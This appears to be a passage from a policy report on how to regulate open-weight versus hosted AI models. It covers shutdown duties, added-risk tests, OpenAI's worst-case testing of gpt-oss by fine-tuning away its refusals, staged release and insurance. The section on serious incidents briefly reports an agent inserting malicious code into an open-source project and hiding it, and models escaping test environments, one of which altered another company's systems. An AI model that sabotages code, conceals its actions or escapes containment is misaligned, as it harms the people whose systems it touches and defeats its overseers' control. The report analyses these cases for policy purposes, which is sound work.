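California's legislature tried to resolve this conflict in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the March version, a developer that could not rule out certain dangerous abilities had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", or "kill switch", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In assessing those abilities, the developer had to include any that would appear only after outside experts had trained the model further.

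Supporters of open models worried that only developers of closed ones could meet SB 1047's shutdown rule, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Legislators then amended the bill to exclude copies obtained under a licence available to anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz had argued that the bill never meant to make developers shut down copies held by other people, and in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* he welcomed the amendment as a clarification. The later text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) limits the rule to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

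The bill dropped a post-release duty that developers of open-weight models could not have met, but it would still have imposed strict duties before release. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. They could not have released the model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

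Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). His objection was to which models the bill covered, so the veto is weak evidence about whether the shutdown rule was a good one. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to keep that ability, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

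### Whether lighter duties reward release

If developers owed less after giving up control of a model, a developer unsure whether to publish its weights would have a financial reason to do so. Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One hosts its model and pays for monitoring, incident reports and corrections. The other publishes its weights and, because it has lost control, owes very little. The second company has lower costs even though it has left the public with less protection.

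Some duties under EU law become lighter when a model's weights are published, including the documentation duty for many free and open-source models. Under Commitment 6 of the European Commission's code of practice, a signatory must protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes or securely deletes them. This is sensible, since protection serves no purpose once anyone can download the weights. The commitment also exempts a model that is less capable than one people can already download, so one company's release can relieve its competitors of the duty to guard their weaker models.

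But publishing the weights makes another of the code's duties harder to meet. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are appropriate to how the developer releases and distributes the model, and robust enough against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might be adequate if the developer also runs filters and can suspend accounts, but much less so if anyone can retrain the weights.

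There is little evidence that developers publish weights to escape legal duties. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, give more ordinary reasons, such as increasing demand for a company's other products and a belief that public scrutiny finds more safety problems. The incentive to escape duties could grow, however, as regulators begin to enforce them on hosted models.

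### What stricter duties would cost

Stricter duties on publication could also do harm. In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, compared restricting, monitoring and promoting open weights. In the chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it acknowledged that restrictions might keep some dangerous abilities from malicious users, but said they would also make it harder for outside researchers to study and improve AI safety, and could drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing models, much of the risk would remain. The agency recommended monitoring rather than immediate restrictions.

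The NTIA also warned against poorly chosen thresholds. Its definition of a powerful "dual-use" model began at 10 billion parameters, but people were already making sexual images of children with far smaller models. A rule based on size could therefore burden large, useful models and miss small ones that people were abusing.

Companies made a similar case in the July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). But they argued that open models increase competition, let organisations control their own data and reduce dependence on a single provider. They also warned that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison,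 *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

The suspension of Fable 5 strengthens the point about dependence, because a business running its own copy of a model would have kept working through a similar order. But the same independence that protects a hospital from unfairly losing its model also prevents anyone from recalling a dangerous version from a criminal.

Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who want to run their own. But Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, also joined, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Buytaert notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. In Amodei's view, open-weight models benefit the public as long as they lack dangerous capabilities, and developers should have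 to test any model above a certain level of capability for safety, whether or not they publish its weights. The two sides are therefore closer than they might appear from the argument over the letter.

The cost of strict duties also depends on how many developers they cover. A university laboratory, unlike OpenAI, usually cannot afford a large testing team. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter say they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

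### Serious incidents with hosted models

Critics of special rules for open weights can point to serious incidents with hosted models. MacCarthy lists several besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured a security test, and it then altered another company's systems. The open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

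MacCarthy concludes that open and closed models should face the same duties to reduce risk. When he wrote in August 2026, Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the next version of its model. He sees no reason why that business decision should excuse Meta from the tests that the closed version needed.

These cases show that hosting a model does not make it safe. They are much weaker evidence that hosted and open-weight models are equally dangerous, because misuse of a private copy is less likely to be discovered.

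Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the attackers' low costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers provide access to hosted models, so a developer may see only the reseller's account and not the attackers behind it.

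Hosts can miss much of this. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) notes Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese AI laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories' aim differed from that of the attackers the NCSC described, but the case shows how many fraudulent accounts a host may have.

The NCSC's finding supports duties for both forms of deployment, since attackers who lose one source of AI can turn to the other. It does not support identical duties, because a host that finds a reseller's account can close it and cut off everyone who uses it, while nobody can cut off the users of a downloaded model. Martin's article does not break down attacks by source, so the finding cannot show which problem is larger.

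The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Getting organisations to fix their own systems may therefore help more against these attacks than any new duty on AI developers.

Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation, would place most duties on companies that provide access to models. He argues that they may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of use. He also wants open models to remain available for cheap defensive work, such as detecting phishing emails on billions of devices.

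This argument is persuasive for misuse through an API. But a private copy may have no access provider, so the developer could be the party able to prevent harm most cheaply, before it publishes the model. Stout's principle would then support some duties before release.

### Risk added to what is already available

Even a dangerous model may add little danger if people can already get something similar. The *added risk* of a release is:

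added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it showed that Kimi K2.7 and other models could write the same exploit as Fable 5. SB 1047 applied similar reasoning by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do. The government would also need clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just send people to another country or download site. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had become this dangerous, but he thought one eventually would.

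Added risk is the right measure for deciding whether one more release matters, but it can let the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. Once one company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, the next can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the same dangers.

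Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose a regulator allows any release that scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous abilities. If ten releases in a row each add 3 points, all ten pass, but the best open model then scores 30 points higher than at the start. The regulator could prevent this by adding a fixed ceiling, or by also comparing each model with those available on a set date.

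Open models are already close behind closed ones in some areas. Lawfare describes an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, which was released in late January 2026, one to two months after the closed models it was compared with. Kimi 2.5 was competitive with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

Testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about what attackers could do after removing them, so it is better to remove them during testing and see how dangerous the model becomes. MacCarthy argues that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This understates the difference between open and closed models, since a host can refuse to offer fine-tuning and can look for customers who copy its model's answers.

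Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the model could become if an attacker modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests and to perform as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks. The training to stop refusals reduced them to almost zero while preserving the model's general ability.

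The strengthened model still did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the strengthened model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

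OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what other open models could do. Wallace and colleagues gave this question more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could not meaningfully intervene afterwards. They found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, and concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They had not given the other models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the strengthened model did not reach High capability, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

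This kind of test is a good partial substitute for a recall, because it covers the model an attacker could create as well as the one the developer plans to release. But OpenAI chose the test, judged the result and made the decision itself. The result also reflects the tools of 2025. If someone finds a much better way to strengthen the model in 2027, OpenAI can test it again but cannot withdraw the copies. Measure 4.1 of the EU code requires signatories to allow a safety margin for later improvements in a model's capabilities and for people getting around its safeguards. That margin should be wider for weights the developer cannot recall.

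The gpt-oss tests also covered only biology and cybersecurity. They would not have found a fault like the misread sign, which can occur without an attacker or hostile training.

### Staged access and insurance

Ordinary faults are easier to find if the developer widens access in stages. The NTIA considered requiring staged release, in which developers would widen access as they learned more about the risks. Özcan and colleagues propose that openness should depend on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a set danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to its health data. Others could experiment with the model in an environment that did not let them copy the weights.

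In the running example, the developer might offer the model only through its API for the first six months. It could search its logs for robots that followed the wrong signs, correct the fault and then publish the corrected weights. People who wanted the weights immediately would have to wait six months, but they would start with a safer model. API use reveals much less about what people could do after retraining the model, so staged access works best alongside worst-case testing. The weights can also leak while access is restricted, as LLaMA's did.

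Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might never be safe enough to publish. For those models, the drawback of staged access would be permanent, because most of the world would never get the weights.

Insurance pays for harm and only indirectly prevents it. A law could require a developer to show, before publishing a powerful model, that it had enough insurance to compensate people the model might injure. An insurer might charge more for weights that nobody can recall, or offer a discount for good testing. The developer would then bear some of the cost of giving up control, and victims might still receive money if the developer later closed.

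An insurer would start from the expected loss:

expected yearly loss = chance of the harm in a year × cost of the harm

If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €20 million in injuries, the expected loss is €20,000 a year, which an insurer could easily cover. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of enabling a €100 billion disaster, the expected loss is €1 million a year, but few insurers could pay the claim. Nobody can estimate the second probability well, because no such disaster has happened.

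The United States deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry private insurance and share the cost of a major accident above that coverage, while capping their liability. A shared fund could work for a few large AI developers, but compulsory insurance might stop a university from publishing a harmless model. Victims would still have to show which model was involved, which is difficult when someone has misused a private copy. Insurance therefore seems most useful for accidents involving identifiable products, such as delivery robots, and least useful for the rare disasters that people fear most from open-weight models.

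### Three rules for the misread sign

Lawmakers could give every developer identical duties, scale duties to the control each developer has, or require the same level of safety and let developers reach it in different ways. The table shows how each rule would apply to the misread sign.

| Rule | Hosted model | Developer's own fleet | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical duties | The developer corrects every copy by a fixed date | The same, if every robot is in contact | The developer breaks the law whenever someone keeps an old copy |
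| Duties scaled to control | It restricts steering, corrects the model and tells customers | It grounds or restricts the robots, then updates them | It publishes a correction and a warning, and asks hosts to act |
| One required level of safety | It can rely partly on fast correction | It can rely partly on restricting and updating the robots | It must make the fault rarer before publishing |

Imposing the same duties on every type of deployment works badly. A law that requires every copy to be corrected effectively bans open-weight models, including harmless ones. If lawmakers weaken the duty until any developer can meet it, a host might only have to post a warning about a fault it could fix the same day.

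Scaling duties to each developer's control avoids both problems and makes good use of what the developer can do after a fault appears. But it gives less protection to people near robots running the published weights than to people near the developer's own fleet, even though a collision would hurt both groups equally.

The third rule starts from the danger to the public. As an invented example, suppose robots make 100,000 trips a day under each form of deployment, and the fault causes one dangerous turn per million trips. The developer discovers the fault on day 30, corrects the hosted model on day 32 and updates its fleet on day 42. Half the robots using the published weights switch to a corrected version on day 60, and the others never do. For simplicity, the robots that switch in each group all do so on the same day.

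dangerous turns = fault rate × trips made with the faulty version

| Form of deployment | Faulty trips in the first year | Dangerous turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 32 × 100,000 = 3.2 million | 3.2 |
| Developer's own fleet | 42 × 100,000 = 4.2 million | 4.2 |
| Open-weight model | (60 × 100,000) + (305 × 50,000) = 21.25 million | 21.25 |

If the law allowed no more than five expected dangerous turns in the first year, the hosted model and the fleet would meet the limit, but the open-weight model would not. Its developer would have to reduce the fault to about one dangerous turn in 4.25 million trips before publishing. It could do so by testing the model for longer, improving how it reads signs, or keeping it on the API until the fault was rare enough. The open-weight model would face a stricter test because its fault would last longer. A developer with a model that already met the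 limit could publish at once.

The rule works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A robot company can count wrong turns, but nobody can reliably estimate how many people will try to use a model for a biological attack or how many will succeed. For misuse like this, a regulator would have to rely on worst-case tests, comparisons with existing models and a generous safety margin. It would also need to review the developer's testing, since a company that wants to publish a model has a reason to choose easy tests.

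The second and third rules can work together. Developers could have to meet a common level of safety before publishing a model, and their duties when a fault appears later could depend on how much control they still have. The developer of the sign-reading model would have to meet the limit before releasing the weights. If someone later found a worse fault, the developer would still have to warn users and offer a correction, but would not break the law just because a stranger kept the old file.
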